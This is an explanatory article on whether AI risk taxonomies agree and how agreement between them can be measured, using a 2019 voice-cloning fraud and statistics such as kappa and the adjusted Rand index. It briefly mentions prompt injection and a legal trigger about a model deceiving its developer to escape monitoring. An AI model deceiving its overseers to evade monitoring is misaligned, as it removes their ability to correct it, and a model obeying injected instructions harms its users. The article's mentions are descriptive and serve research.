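# Do AI risk taxonomies agree, and how can agreement be tested?

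## What is an AI risk taxonomy, and why are there so many?

An AI risk taxonomy is a set of defined categories for the ways artificial intelligence can do damage. Some taxonomies have four categories and others have dozens, often arranged in two levels, with narrow categories under broad ones. Companies use them to decide what to test before releasing a product, regulators to decide which products need rules, and researchers to count what has already gone wrong.

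*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. It reports that people in the field use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem. If so, reading two taxonomies side by side does not settle whether they cover the same risks, however similar or different they look.

### The basic terms, and a telephone call

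A real crime helps distinguish the terms. In March 2019, a caller who sounded like the boss of a British energy firm's chief executive phoned the executive and demanded an urgent transfer. The executive sent €220,000. ITPro's *Fraudsters use AI voice manipulation to steal £200,000* attributed the voice to AI software used by an unknown group. The case is now number 200 in the AI Incident Database, a public archive. Its entry, *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic Voice of a UK-Based Firm's CEO's Boss*, still includes the word "allegedly" in its description and relies on a single newspaper report.

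Software that can copy a voice is a *hazard*, meaning a source or situation that could cause harm. The *harm* is the damage, here the lost money. *Risk* is the possibility that the hazard leads to the harm, and engineers usually gauge it by combining how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) takes these definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, and notes that people use the three words interchangeably in everyday speech. A *mitigation* is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as a rule that nobody moves money in response to a phone call without first calling back on a known number.

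An *incident* is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, though definitions differ on whether near misses count. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the main definitions and found that those of the OECD and the European Union's AI Act cover only harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database also accepts near misses. California's SB 53 can require a report before anyone is hurt, if a highly capable model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Voice Used in CEO Impersonation Scam* (2020) classes what appears to be the energy firm's case as an incident because the loss actually happened. If the executive had hung up, the AI Incident Database could still have accepted the call, but the OECD would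 presumably have classed it as a hazard.

A *large language model* is a program that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Language models are involved in many of the incidents, and they now also do much of the classifying. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads the reports in the AI Incident Database and classifies each incident under five taxonomies, because there are too many reports for people to read carefully.

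### Six kinds of scheme

Schemes differ most by what they are for, and the purpose decides what kind of thing goes into the boxes.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, the database behind Slattery and colleagues' count, is an attempt to fit the categories from other taxonomies into one frame. It has two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy asks whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Each question also allows the answer "Other", so there are 27 possible combinations. The domain taxonomy, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines in full, has seven domains and 24 subdomains. They range from discrimination and misinformation to the environmental impact of data centres and the welfare of AI systems.

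Incident coding schemes describe events. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) presents one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose staff had spent a year annotating about 100 incidents. A coder decides whether the harm was tangible, meaning that an outsider could observe and verify it, as with an injury or lost money, or intangible, as with a violation of civil rights. The coder also separates harm events, which happened, from harm issues, which reasonably could have. The harm must be directly linked to the AI system's behaviour, meaning that it would not have occurred without that behaviour. CSET meant the scheme to be adapted, and expects each organisation to add its own categories and record what it changed.

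A similar but finer-grained taxonomy comes from AIAAIC, a repository of more than 1,500 incidents and controversies involving AI and other automation. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) divides harm into nine types and 69 specific harms. A coder may assign as many of them to one incident as seem to fit.

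The EU AI Act sorts AI systems, and each category carries legal duties. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out four tiers:

- unacceptable risk, which the Act bans;
- high risk, which it permits subject to a set of requirements;
- transparency risk, which brings duties of disclosure;
- minimal or no risk, which it leaves to voluntary codes.

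AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a list of hazards for testing chatbots. Its 12 categories include violent crimes, privacy, defamation and suicide. For each category, Ghosh and colleagues describe 1,000 practice prompts and 1,000 confidential prompts, all meant to elicit a dangerous or illegal reply. The categories are used to classify machine-written text. The list is widely used; MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models have been benchmarked.

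Security specialists keep a different kind of list, which covers attacks on AI systems. The 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10 for large language model applications begins with prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that the model will read. MITRE ATLAS is a larger catalogue that groups attackers' techniques under more than a dozen tactics, listed roughly in the order they occur in an attack.

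The companies that build the most capable models have the shortest lists. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three categories of dangerous abilities a model might acquire: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company sets thresholds for each at which it must have stronger safeguards in place. The categories do not include ordinary fraud, which makes sense for a document about catastrophes.

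### Sorting by cause and sorting by consequence

Taxonomies also differ in how they decide that two cases are alike. Sidhu and colleagues separate taxonomies that classify incidents by cause from those that classify them by harm. They place MIT's causal taxonomy and Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) in the first group. GMF records an AI system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical fault behind its failure. They place CSET's scheme and MIT's domain taxonomy in the second group.

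Comparing two cases makes the difference clearer. Hoffmann and Frase's examples of tangible harm include a 2019 deepfake scam on a British firm, almost certainly the same telephone call, and stock market crashes in which automated trading systems played a part. CSET's scheme classes both as financial loss. MIT's causal taxonomy classes the fraud as human and intentional, but would class a crash that a trading program set off by mistake as AI-caused and unintentional, so the two would share only their timing, after deployment. Grouping them together would suit an insurer adding up losses, but someone trying to prevent further cases would want them separated, because a rule that staff must call back to verify payment requests does nothing about a runaway trading program.

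Causes are also harder to identify. CSET worked from public reports, which Hoffmann and Frase say often lack technical detail because developers rarely publish it. GMF partly addresses this by tagging each label as "known" or "potential". Sidhu and colleagues add that categories based on technology become outdated as the technology changes. A scheme from before the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

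In practice, few taxonomies classify risks by a single principle. Slattery and colleagues describe the MIT domain taxonomy as a classification by effects, but one of its seven domains is "Malicious Actors", which is a cause, and another covers AI systems that fail or pursue their own goals. Financial loss has no heading, so losing money to a swindler and losing it to a faulty program would fall under different domains, even though the effect is the same.

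### One fraud under four schemes

Here is where the 2019 call goes in four of these schemes. The MIT labels come from the AI Incident Database, where a machine assigned them. The other three placements follow from the published definitions.

| Scheme | What it sorts | Where the cloned-voice fraud goes |
|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Risks, by cause and by domain | Human, intentional, post-deployment; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
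| AIAAIC | Harms to people, organisations and society | Impersonation/identity theft, and financial/earnings loss |
| EU AI Act | AI systems and practices | Transparency tier for an ordinary voice generator; possibly the banned tier for a system that someone deploys to deceive |
| AILuminate | Written replies from a chatbot | Nonviolent crimes, if a chatbot helped to write the script; no place for the call itself |

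The AIAAIC entry has two labels because there were two victims. The boss lost control of their identity, which counts as a harm to autonomy, and the firm lost money.

The AI Act is harder to apply to this case. It entered into force in 2024, so applying it to 2019 is hypothetical, and it assigns its tiers to systems, so the answer depends on what exactly is being classified. Voice-cloning software sold to make audiobooks would ordinarily bring only disclosure duties, but using it to defraud someone might be prohibited. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines include, as an example of prohibited manipulation, a chatbot that imitates a friend or relative with a synthetic voice and so causes scams and significant harm. The energy firm's case is similar, but there a person seems to have run the fraud with the software as a tool. The guidelines are also non-binding,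 as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes, so a court could read the ban differently.

In AILuminate, Ghosh and colleagues put fraud and scams under nonviolent crimes, together with arson, drug offences and hacking. But the benchmark could not have covered this scam, which used a cloned voice on a telephone line, because each test consists of one typed prompt and one typed reply. They also state that the taxonomy is for hazardous content and that they did not develop it to assess the risk of actual harm.

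These answers can all be true at once: a human did this on purpose, one person lost an identity and a company lost money, the law may forbid the practice, and a chatbot should refuse to help. A contradiction would need two answers to the same question, for instance if one coder using MIT's causal taxonomy recorded "human" as the responsible entity and another recorded "AI".

### Why schemes multiply

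Much of the variety exists because taxonomies are written for different users. Abercrombie and colleagues argue that existing taxonomies reflect their creators' goals and biases, cater mostly to practitioners and governments, and leave out the public, so they wrote a new one. The MIT team, working from 74 frameworks, also added two.

Taxonomies also differ because they serve different purposes. A regulator must be able to enforce a legal category, and a tester must be able to write prompts for a test category. For example, MLCommons explains that its AILuminate benchmark leaves out hazards such as bias because it tests single exchanges, and these hazards show up only over a longer context or repeated interactions.

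Schemes also get revised, and old versions stay in circulation. The severity scale in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* began with ten categories adapted from CSET and has since gained three. The MIT domain taxonomy has 24 subdomains on its own site and 23 in the AI Incident Database's description of it. The database files the voice fraud under 4.3, but MIT's site now lists fraud under 4.2 and uses 4.3 for cyberattacks and weapons. Merging the two sources by number would therefore misclassify the voice fraud.

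Sidhu and colleagues do not see the number of taxonomies as a problem in itself, because several taxonomies can describe different aspects of the same event. They think conflicting *definitions* of an incident cause real friction, because a definition determines who must report what. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* follows this principle by including CSET, GMF and MIT together. The argument is convincing for taxonomies that classify different things, such as causes and harms, but weaker for CSET and AIAAIC, which both classify harms, using different categories.

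The practical worry is that an organisation will adopt one taxonomy and forget that it is incomplete. In ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, Peter Slattery, who led the MIT project, described a concern that decision-makers would consult incomplete overviews and develop "collective blind spots". This was a concern rather than a finding, but it is plausible. For example, a chatbot earns AILuminate's top grade, "Excellent", if fewer than 0.1% of its replies break the rules. The grade does not cover bias, but a company that buys the chatbot because of it might well assume that it does, since "Excellent" seems to describe the whole product. Ghosh and colleagues do warn that the results apply only to specific hazard categories and uses.

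Reading a taxonomy's list of categories isn't enough to identify such gaps. Abercrombie and colleagues compared their nine harm types with eight other schemes and found that three, including the OECD's, had no place for financial and business harm. Yet the OECD's incident monitor files the cloned-voice fraud under "Economic/Property", so at least one of the three gaps may be mostly a difference in naming.

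## What would it mean for two taxonomies to agree, and how is it measured?

Two taxonomies can agree in at least four ways. They can cover the same risks, draw the same boundaries between categories, lead people to put the same cases in the same categories, or lead to the same decisions. Agreement in one of these ways is only weak evidence of agreement in the others.

Twelve invented incidents help to keep these senses apart. In three, a swindler uses AI to steal money, and in another three, someone uses AI to injure a person, for example by steering a drone at them. In three more, a faulty program loses money, and in the last three, a faulty machine injures someone. A *cause scheme* sorts the incidents into "malicious use" and "malfunction", while a *consequence scheme* sorts them into "financial loss" and "physical injury". Each category contains six incidents.

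### Four senses of agreement

The cause scheme and the consequence scheme have the same coverage, because each can classify all twelve incidents, but they group the incidents differently. The consequence scheme classifies half of the cause scheme's "malicious use" cases as financial losses and half as injuries. Checking both schemes only for gaps would not reveal this difference.

Two taxonomies can define their shared categories identically but differ in coverage. Suppose two organisations copy the definition of AI harm from CSET, the Georgetown research centre, word for word, and one then adds a category for environmental damage. Their coders may also disagree about particular cases without misreading the definition. CSET requires that the harm would not have occurred without the AI system's behaviour. One coder might reason that the cloned voice convinced the energy firm's executive in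 2019, and another that a good human mimic would have managed it just as well.

Two taxonomies can assign cases the same way even though their boundaries differ, as long as no case has yet fallen between those boundaries. For example, the OECD's definition of an incident excludes near misses and the AI Incident Database's includes them, but the two definitions would agree on every case in a file of only completed frauds.

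Organizations can classify a risk differently and still respond to it in the same way. If a caller uses a synthetic voice to request a payment, an insurer may file the call under financial loss and a security team may file it under impersonation, yet both may tell staff to call back before they pay. Two banks might also both file the call under fraud but respond differently, with one banning payment requests by telephone and the other buying software to detect synthetic voices.

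Each sense needs its own kind of evidence:

| Sense of agreement | What to compare | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Same coverage | Each scheme against one reference list of risks | Share of the list that each scheme mentions |
| Same boundaries | Definitions, or how the schemes group the same cases | A crosswalk (a table linking the categories of two schemes), adjusted Rand index, conditional entropy |
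| Same assignment | Labels from people who work independently on the same cases | Kappa, Krippendorff's alpha |
| Same decisions | What people do after using each scheme | Differences in choices, spending or outcomes |

Which of these matters depends on what the taxonomies are used for. A company checking for overlooked risks needs to compare coverage, while a researcher merging two incident databases needs to compare boundaries and assignment. Taxonomies arguably exist to inform decisions, but agreement on decisions is the hardest kind to study, because a fair test needs comparable people to work with different taxonomies.

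### Construct validity

Coders can agree perfectly and all be wrong. Anyone who codes the 2019 call from its single newspaper report will probably record an AI-generated voice. If the caller was a skilled mimic, adding more coders would probably just repeat the mistake and increase the number who agree on it.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a category captures what it is meant to capture. Psychologists needed the idea because nobody can observe a person's anxiety directly to check whether an anxiety test works. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that testers must therefore rely on indirect evidence. They imagine a Test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam (1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none). This correlation alone doesn't show that Test X measures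 proneness to anxiety, because the test might equally measure academic ambition. But the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They have almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that connects a construct to observations and other constructs a *nomological network*. The network has to generate predictions that could fail, and other people have to be able to accept or reject it. In their example, one user of an aggressiveness test defines aggressiveness as overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, so the evidence that convinces one of them that the test works will convince the other that it doesn't.

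An AI risk category could be tested in a similar way. If "malicious use" is more than a heading, the cases under it should share features that were not used to define it. The call-back rule, for example, should reduce thefts by swindlers but not losses from faulty programs. Separating the two would then help predict which measures work. If many measures affected both equally, the distinction would be of little use for prevention, even if coders applied it consistently.

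Agreement is also more informative when it rests on independent evidence. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible. Validity, at the other end of a continuum, is agreement between attempts whose methods are as different as possible. Agreement between two coders who read the same newspaper article is at the reliability end. It would be better evidence about what happened if one coder had read the article and the other the police file.

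Campbell and Fiske want different methods of measuring one trait to agree (*convergent validity*), but they also want measures of different traits to stay distinct (*discriminant validity*). They test for both with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations among several traits, each measured in several ways. The results they collected from earlier research were mostly poor. In a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, schoolchildren judged one another's courtesy and honesty and also took a word-association test of the same traits. The children's ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy on the word test. Apparently the children were mostly recording a general impression of each classmate.

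Someone coding AI incidents could do the same, deciding that an incident is serious and then ticking privacy, autonomy and reputation together. Schemes such as AIAAIC's, which allow any number of harms per incident, seem especially vulnerable to this. The counts would then look like evidence that these harms tend to occur together.

### Same name, different thing

A *jingle fallacy* is assuming two things are the same because they share a name, and a *jangle fallacy* is assuming they are different because their names differ. The psychologist Truman Kelley added "jangle" in 1927 as a counterpart to "jingle", which was already in use.

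Assuming that category 4.3 of the MIT domain taxonomy always means the same thing would be a jingle fallacy, because its meaning differs between copies of the taxonomy. If the OECD's "Economic/Property" and AIAAIC's financial and business harm turn out to contain much the same cases, treating them as different because their names differ would be a jangle fallacy.

Social intelligence is a well-documented case of jangle in psychology. Some researchers in the 1930s hoped to measure it separately from ordinary mental ability. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed R. L. Thorndike's 1936 data on a social intelligence test. The test's section on sense of humour correlated 0.48 with an ordinary comprehension test, but only 0.30 with the social intelligence test's section on memory for names and faces. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data completely failed to establish social intelligence as a separate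 dimension.

Language researchers face the same problem when they build automatic measures of social concepts. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) coded 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 on seven aspects of validity and reliability, and found that the most diagnostic kinds of evidence were comparatively scarce. It warns that results may accumulate under one label even though the underlying variables differ. It calls this a textbook setting for the jangle fallacy, but by the usual definition it is a jingle fallacy.

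Software can now screen for such confusions. *semanticfa* (2026) describes a package that turns texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. For each pair of psychological scales, the package compares how similar the names are with how similar the questions are. Similar names with dissimilar questions suggest jingle, and the opposite pattern suggests jangle. The approach comes from the psychologists Wulff and Mata, who tried it on 459 scales. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) judges some of their results plausible but the cut-off for flagging a pair largely arbitrary.

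The same calculation would work on the names and definitions of AI risk categories, and it would take little effort. But it compares wording, and the two coders disagreed about the energy firm even though they were using the same wording.

### Can a convention be wrong?

Validity may not apply to AI risk taxonomies. A risk taxonomy may be a convention, like a library's shelving system, that helps the people who share it but is neither true nor false. The EU AI Act's high-risk tier seems to be a convention of this kind, since a system belongs there because the law puts it there.

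Cronbach and Meehl concede part of the point when they write that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'", and that people can sort any complex set of things in several non-equivalent ways. For example, nothing about the twelve invented incidents makes the cause scheme truer than the consequence scheme.

But a convention can still be a poor one if coders can't apply it consistently, or if it leads people to worse decisions than some alternative would. A classification that helps people make better decisions has *utility*, whether or not it marks a real division in the world.

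People also tend to infer more from a convention than its makers intended. Someone who sees that a product is "high risk" will probably infer that such products do more damage than those in the minimal-risk tier, which is a factual claim that incident data could contradict. Psychiatrists had a similar argument over whether their diagnoses identify real disorders, and drew up formal criteria for deciding. For AI, a reasonable rule is to require construct validity of any category that people use to explain or predict, and only consistency and usefulness of a category that just assigns obligations.

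A category can also start as a convenience and become something better. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature, which people first judged by touch. They accepted the mercury thermometer partly because it agreed with touch, but it gave more regular results, and eventually they trusted it more than touch.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Consistency between coders, or *inter-rater reliability*, is the easiest of these qualities to quantify. Two people independently label the same incidents, and someone counts the matches.

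The raw percentage of agreement can be high even when one observer ignores the subjects. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of statistics notes from the University of York, gives the example of an observer who labels 20 of 100 subjects "yes" and the rest "no", and a colleague who labels all 100 "no". They agree on 80% of the subjects, though the colleague could have given those labels without looking at anyone.

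Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Suppose that two coders sort 100 incidents into malicious use and malfunction, with this result:

| | Coder B: malicious use | Coder B: malfunction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: malicious use | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Coder A: malfunction | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The coders agree on 80 incidents, so the observed agreement is 0.80. The chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if each coder kept the same totals but chose independently of the other. Each coder picks malicious use half the time, so both would pick it for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the incidents. Both would also pick malfunction for 0.25 of the incidents, so the chance agreement is 0.50.

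The coders therefore beat chance by 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. The most by which anyone could have beaten it is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. Kappa is the first of these numbers divided by the second:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60

Kappa is 1 when the coders agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that.

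### When one category is much more common

Now suppose that most incidents in the file involve malicious use. Both coders choose it for 85 incidents, both choose malfunction for 5, and they disagree about 10, with 5 each way. Observed agreement rises to 90%. But each coder now uses "malicious use" for 90% of incidents, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is lower than in the balanced file even though the coders agree more often.

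Statisticians sometimes call this the kappa paradox, and the effect can be large. The York notes derive a formula for kappa when two coders make independent errors and are equally accurate on both categories. If each coder is right 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of cases, however common each category is. But the formula gives a kappa of 0.64 when the two categories are equally common and about 0.25 when one makes up only 5% of cases, even though the coders are just as accurate.

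Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, used real data from two specialists who examined the eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each dog was fit for breeding. On the left eyes, the specialists agreed in 53 of 60 cases (88%), but kappa was only 0.18. Kowalska and colleagues then artificially rebalanced the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, without changing the number of disagreements, and kappa rose to 0.77.

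For anyone who relies on the examination to catch diseased dogs, the kappa of 0.18 is more informative than the 88% agreement, because the two specialists agreed on only one dog that should not breed and disagreed about seven. The same applies to the lopsided file of incidents. When one coder chose malfunction, the other agreed only half the time, compared with 80% of the time in the balanced file.

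This matters for AI incidents because the rare categories may be the ones that people care about most. An alternative, prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, equals twice the observed agreement, minus 1. It would give the lopsided file 0.80 and the balanced file 0.60, which reverses kappa's ranking and hides the disagreement over malfunctions. Kowalska and colleagues recommend such statistics as an aid to interpreting kappa, not as a replacement. The better remedy is to publish the agreement for each category, or the whole table. *Measuring agreement among several raters*, which extends kappa to larger groups of coders, also advises checking each category's contribution.

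Kappas from two sets of incidents are therefore also not directly comparable if the sets have different mixes of incidents. Nor are kappas comparable across different numbers of categories. The York notes describe 94 people who answered a question about coughing twice, once on paper and once in an interview. Merging "no" with "don't know" raised the raw agreement from 73% to 78% but lowered kappa from 0.41 to 0.39. In other data, merging neighbouring categories raised kappa. So if coders score higher on MIT's seven domains than on its 24 subdomains, the number of categories may account for part of the difference.

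### Ordered scales and larger teams

Ordinary kappa counts all disagreements equally. That is reasonable for a list of domains, which have no natural order, but less so for a severity scale, where confusing "minor" with "moderate" is a smaller mistake than confusing "minor" with "catastrophic".

*Weighted kappa* counts bigger disagreements more heavily. The calculation adds up the coders' disagreements, each multiplied by its weight, and divides by the total expected by chance. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the result. In an example from the York notes, a doctor and a health visitor each rated the health of 366 patients as poor, fair, good or excellent. They gave the same rating only 44% of the time, and ordinary kappa was 0.13. With weights equal to the number of steps between the two ratings, kappa rose to 0.23.

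The underlying table explains the rise. The doctor and the health visitor were one step apart on 176 patients, almost exactly the 175 expected by chance, so they could not separate neighbouring grades. But they were two steps apart on only 27 patients, compared with 54 expected by chance, and chose opposite extremes, three steps apart, for only one, compared with seven.

However, the score depends on the choice of weights. Squaring them, which is also common, raises it to 0.35 for the same data. A researcher who picks the weights after seeing the results can therefore improve the score considerably without changing any ratings. Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, specify that the weights should be set before the data are collected. Cohen wanted a committee of experts to set them, but according to the York notes, most people probably use the weights their software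 offers.

Volunteers on incident databases come and go, so different people may code different incidents, and some labels may be missing. *Krippendorff's alpha* allows for any number of coders and for missing labels. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

His simplest example has two observers, Meg and Owen, who each label ten items 0 or 1. They disagree on four items, so the observed disagreement is 0.40. The disagreement expected by chance comes from pooling all 20 labels, which gives fourteen 0s and six 1s. Two labels drawn at random from this pool differ about 44.2% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or about 0.095, which means Meg and Owen's 60% agreement is only slightly better than chance.

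Alpha differs from kappa mainly in that it works out chance agreement from the bag of all the labels, rather than from each coder's separate habits. Because the bag ignores who gave which label, it can hold labels from any number of people. A larger example of Krippendorff's has four observers, twelve items and seven missing labels. One item has only one label, which is left out because there is nothing to compare it with. Alpha is 0.743 if the five categories have no order. It rises to 0.815 if they are ranks, because most of the disagreements are between neighbouring ranks.

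### "Fair" and "substantial"

Researchers often describe kappa values using labels from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. A kappa below 0 is "poor", 0 to 0.20 is "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", and 0.81 to 1 is "almost perfect".

Landis and Koch called their divisions of the kappa scale "clearly arbitrary". They wanted consistent terms for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients by how certain a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis was. The neurologists agreed on 43% of 149 patients from Winnipeg, which gives a kappa of 0.208. That value falls between "slight", which ends at 0.20, and "fair", which starts at 0.21.

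Banerjee and colleagues report that the labels became standards in the literature anyway. They suggest different labels, with a kappa below about 0.40 counting as poor and one above about 0.75 as excellent. A kappa of 0.30 is therefore "poor" by their labels but "fair" by the standard ones.

How much agreement is enough depends on what the label is used for. In the balanced file, with a kappa of 0.60, coders disagreed on one incident in five. That may be tolerable for a chart of broad trends, provided the errors run about equally in both directions, but it would be alarming if the label decided whether a company had to report to a regulator.

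### Comparing two whole taxonomies

Kappa works only if both coders use the same categories. It cannot compare the cause scheme with the consequence scheme, because "malfunction" will never match "physical injury". One solution is to ignore the category names and look at pairs of incidents. Twelve incidents make 66 pairs, and under each scheme the two incidents in a pair fall into either the same category or different ones.

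A third scheme has four boxes: deliberate theft, deliberate injury, accidental loss and accidental injury. It splits each of the cause scheme's groups in half, giving four groups of three incidents. The cause scheme puts 30 pairs of incidents together, including all 12 pairs that the four-box scheme puts together. Random assignment to groups of these sizes would put about 5.45 pairs (30 × 12 / 66) together in both schemes, on average.

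Like kappa, the *adjusted Rand index* divides the excess over chance by the largest possible excess. It takes the average of the two schemes' own counts as the maximum count, here (30 + 12) / 2 = 21, so the index is (12 − 5.45) / (21 − 5.45) = 0.42.

For the consequence scheme, each side has 30 pairs, 12 of which they share. The expected number of shared pairs by chance is 13.64 and the maximum is 30, so the index is (12 − 13.64) / (30 − 13.64), or −0.10, which means the overlap is slightly smaller than expected by chance.

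The −0.10 seems right, but the 0.42 understates the four-box scheme's agreement. An incident's box always determines its category in the other scheme. For example, a deliberate theft always belongs under malicious use. The index is low only because the four-box scheme is finer.

*Conditional entropy* measures how much uncertainty about a case's label in one scheme remains once its label in the other is known. Its unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For each category of the known scheme, the calculation takes the share p of cases that fall under each label of the other scheme and adds up −p × log₂(p) across those labels. It then averages these sums, weighting each category by its number of cases.

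Every case in "deliberate theft" is malicious use, so no uncertainty about the cause remains, and none remains in the other three boxes either. In "financial loss", half the cases are malicious use and half are malfunctions, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The uncertainty would also be one bit without any information about the incident, so knowing this consequence label does not help predict the cause.

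| Compared with the cause scheme | Adjusted Rand index | Uncertainty about the cause label, given the other label | Uncertainty about the other label, given the cause label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-box scheme | 0.42 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Consequence scheme | −0.10 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Translation between two taxonomies can be accurate in one direction but not the other. Moving from four categories to two loses detail but makes no errors. In the other direction, someone who has only the cause label has to guess between deliberate theft and deliberate injury. A single score for how well the taxonomies match will usually hide this difference.

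Measured by conditional entropy, a scheme that gave every incident its own category would translate perfectly into any other scheme, even though it would be useless. Its adjusted Rand index with the cause scheme would be zero, which is a good reason to report both measures. Small samples can also make translation look better than it is. MIT's 24 subdomains and AIAAIC's 69 specific harms make 1,656 possible combinations, so in a sample of 100 incidents many of the categories would hold one case or none. A category with only one case leaves no uncertainty, which would greatly inflate the result.

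Both measures also assume that each case has one label per scheme, but AIAAIC lets its coders assign more than one. The method in *Measuring agreement among several raters* allows nested categories and several labels per case, but it measures agreement between coders who use the same scheme.

Coders' mistakes can also make identical taxonomies look different. Suppose the coders in the balanced file had used two taxonomies with identical categories. Their 80% agreement would leave 0.72 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty, and an analyst might conclude that the taxonomies hardly translate into each other. Without measuring how well coders agree *within* each taxonomy, we can't tell whether the categories differ or the coders were inconsistent.

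### How many cases are enough?

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often two coders agree. If they match on 7 incidents out of 10, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson score interval) for their true rate of agreement runs from about 40% to 89%. With two equally common categories, coders who guessed would match half the time, so 7 matches out of 10 don't rule out guessing. Matching on 70 out of 100 narrows the interval to about 60% to 78%.

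Kappa needs more cases than people might expect. The York notes give its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary from sample to sample, as the square root of

p(1 − p) / [n(1 − c)²]

where p is the observed agreement, c is the chance agreement and n is the number of cases. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. For the balanced file, with p = 0.80, c = 0.50 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.08 and the interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.76. That covers most of Landis and Koch's "moderate" and most of their "substantial".

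Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 0.1 would take about 246 incidents. The lopsided file would need over 1,000 by the same formula, because its chance agreement is so high that a few more or fewer matches change kappa a lot. Weighted kappa also needs many cases. To set confidence limits, Banerjee and colleagues cite a minimum of 16 times the square of the number of categories, which is 256 cases for a four-point severity scale and 1,600 for a ten-point one. They call this "inordinately large in most cases".

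These figures assume that the cases are independent, and often they won't be. A dog's two eyes are similar, and Kowalska and colleagues warn that counting them as separate cases makes the interval too narrow. AI incidents come in clusters too. If one gang makes twenty near-identical calls with the same cloned voice, two coders who agree about the first call will almost certainly agree about the other nineteen, so the extra calls add very little evidence that the coders would agree about anything else.

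## Do the published taxonomies cover the same risks?

Published taxonomies mostly do not cover the same risks, at least by the MIT AI Risk Repository's count. Slattery and colleagues checked which of the repository's 24 risk subdomains each published framework mentions. The frameworks mention eight on average, ranging from one to 20. These figures depend on how the MIT team divided risks into subdomains, and the same frameworks could look much more or much less complete on a different list.

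### How the MIT team built its list

In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers for work that combined AI with words such as "taxonomy" and "risk". These searches, along with citation searches and suggestions from experts, produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their choices and moved promising records to the front of the queue. The team screened 7,945 records before concluding, based on its stopping rules, that further screening was unlikely to find anything relevant. They then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Later recommendations added 122 documents, of which 31 qualified, bringing the total to 74.

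To qualify, a document had to be in English and propose its own classification of AI risks that applied across sectors and covered more than one type of risk. All but five of the 74 documents appeared after 2020.

The team then copied every category and subcategory of risk in its original wording, which gave the repository's 1,725 entries. They sorted these using "best fit" framework synthesis. Researchers who use this method start with an existing scheme, try to code the material with it, change the scheme wherever something doesn't fit, and repeat until nearly everything does.

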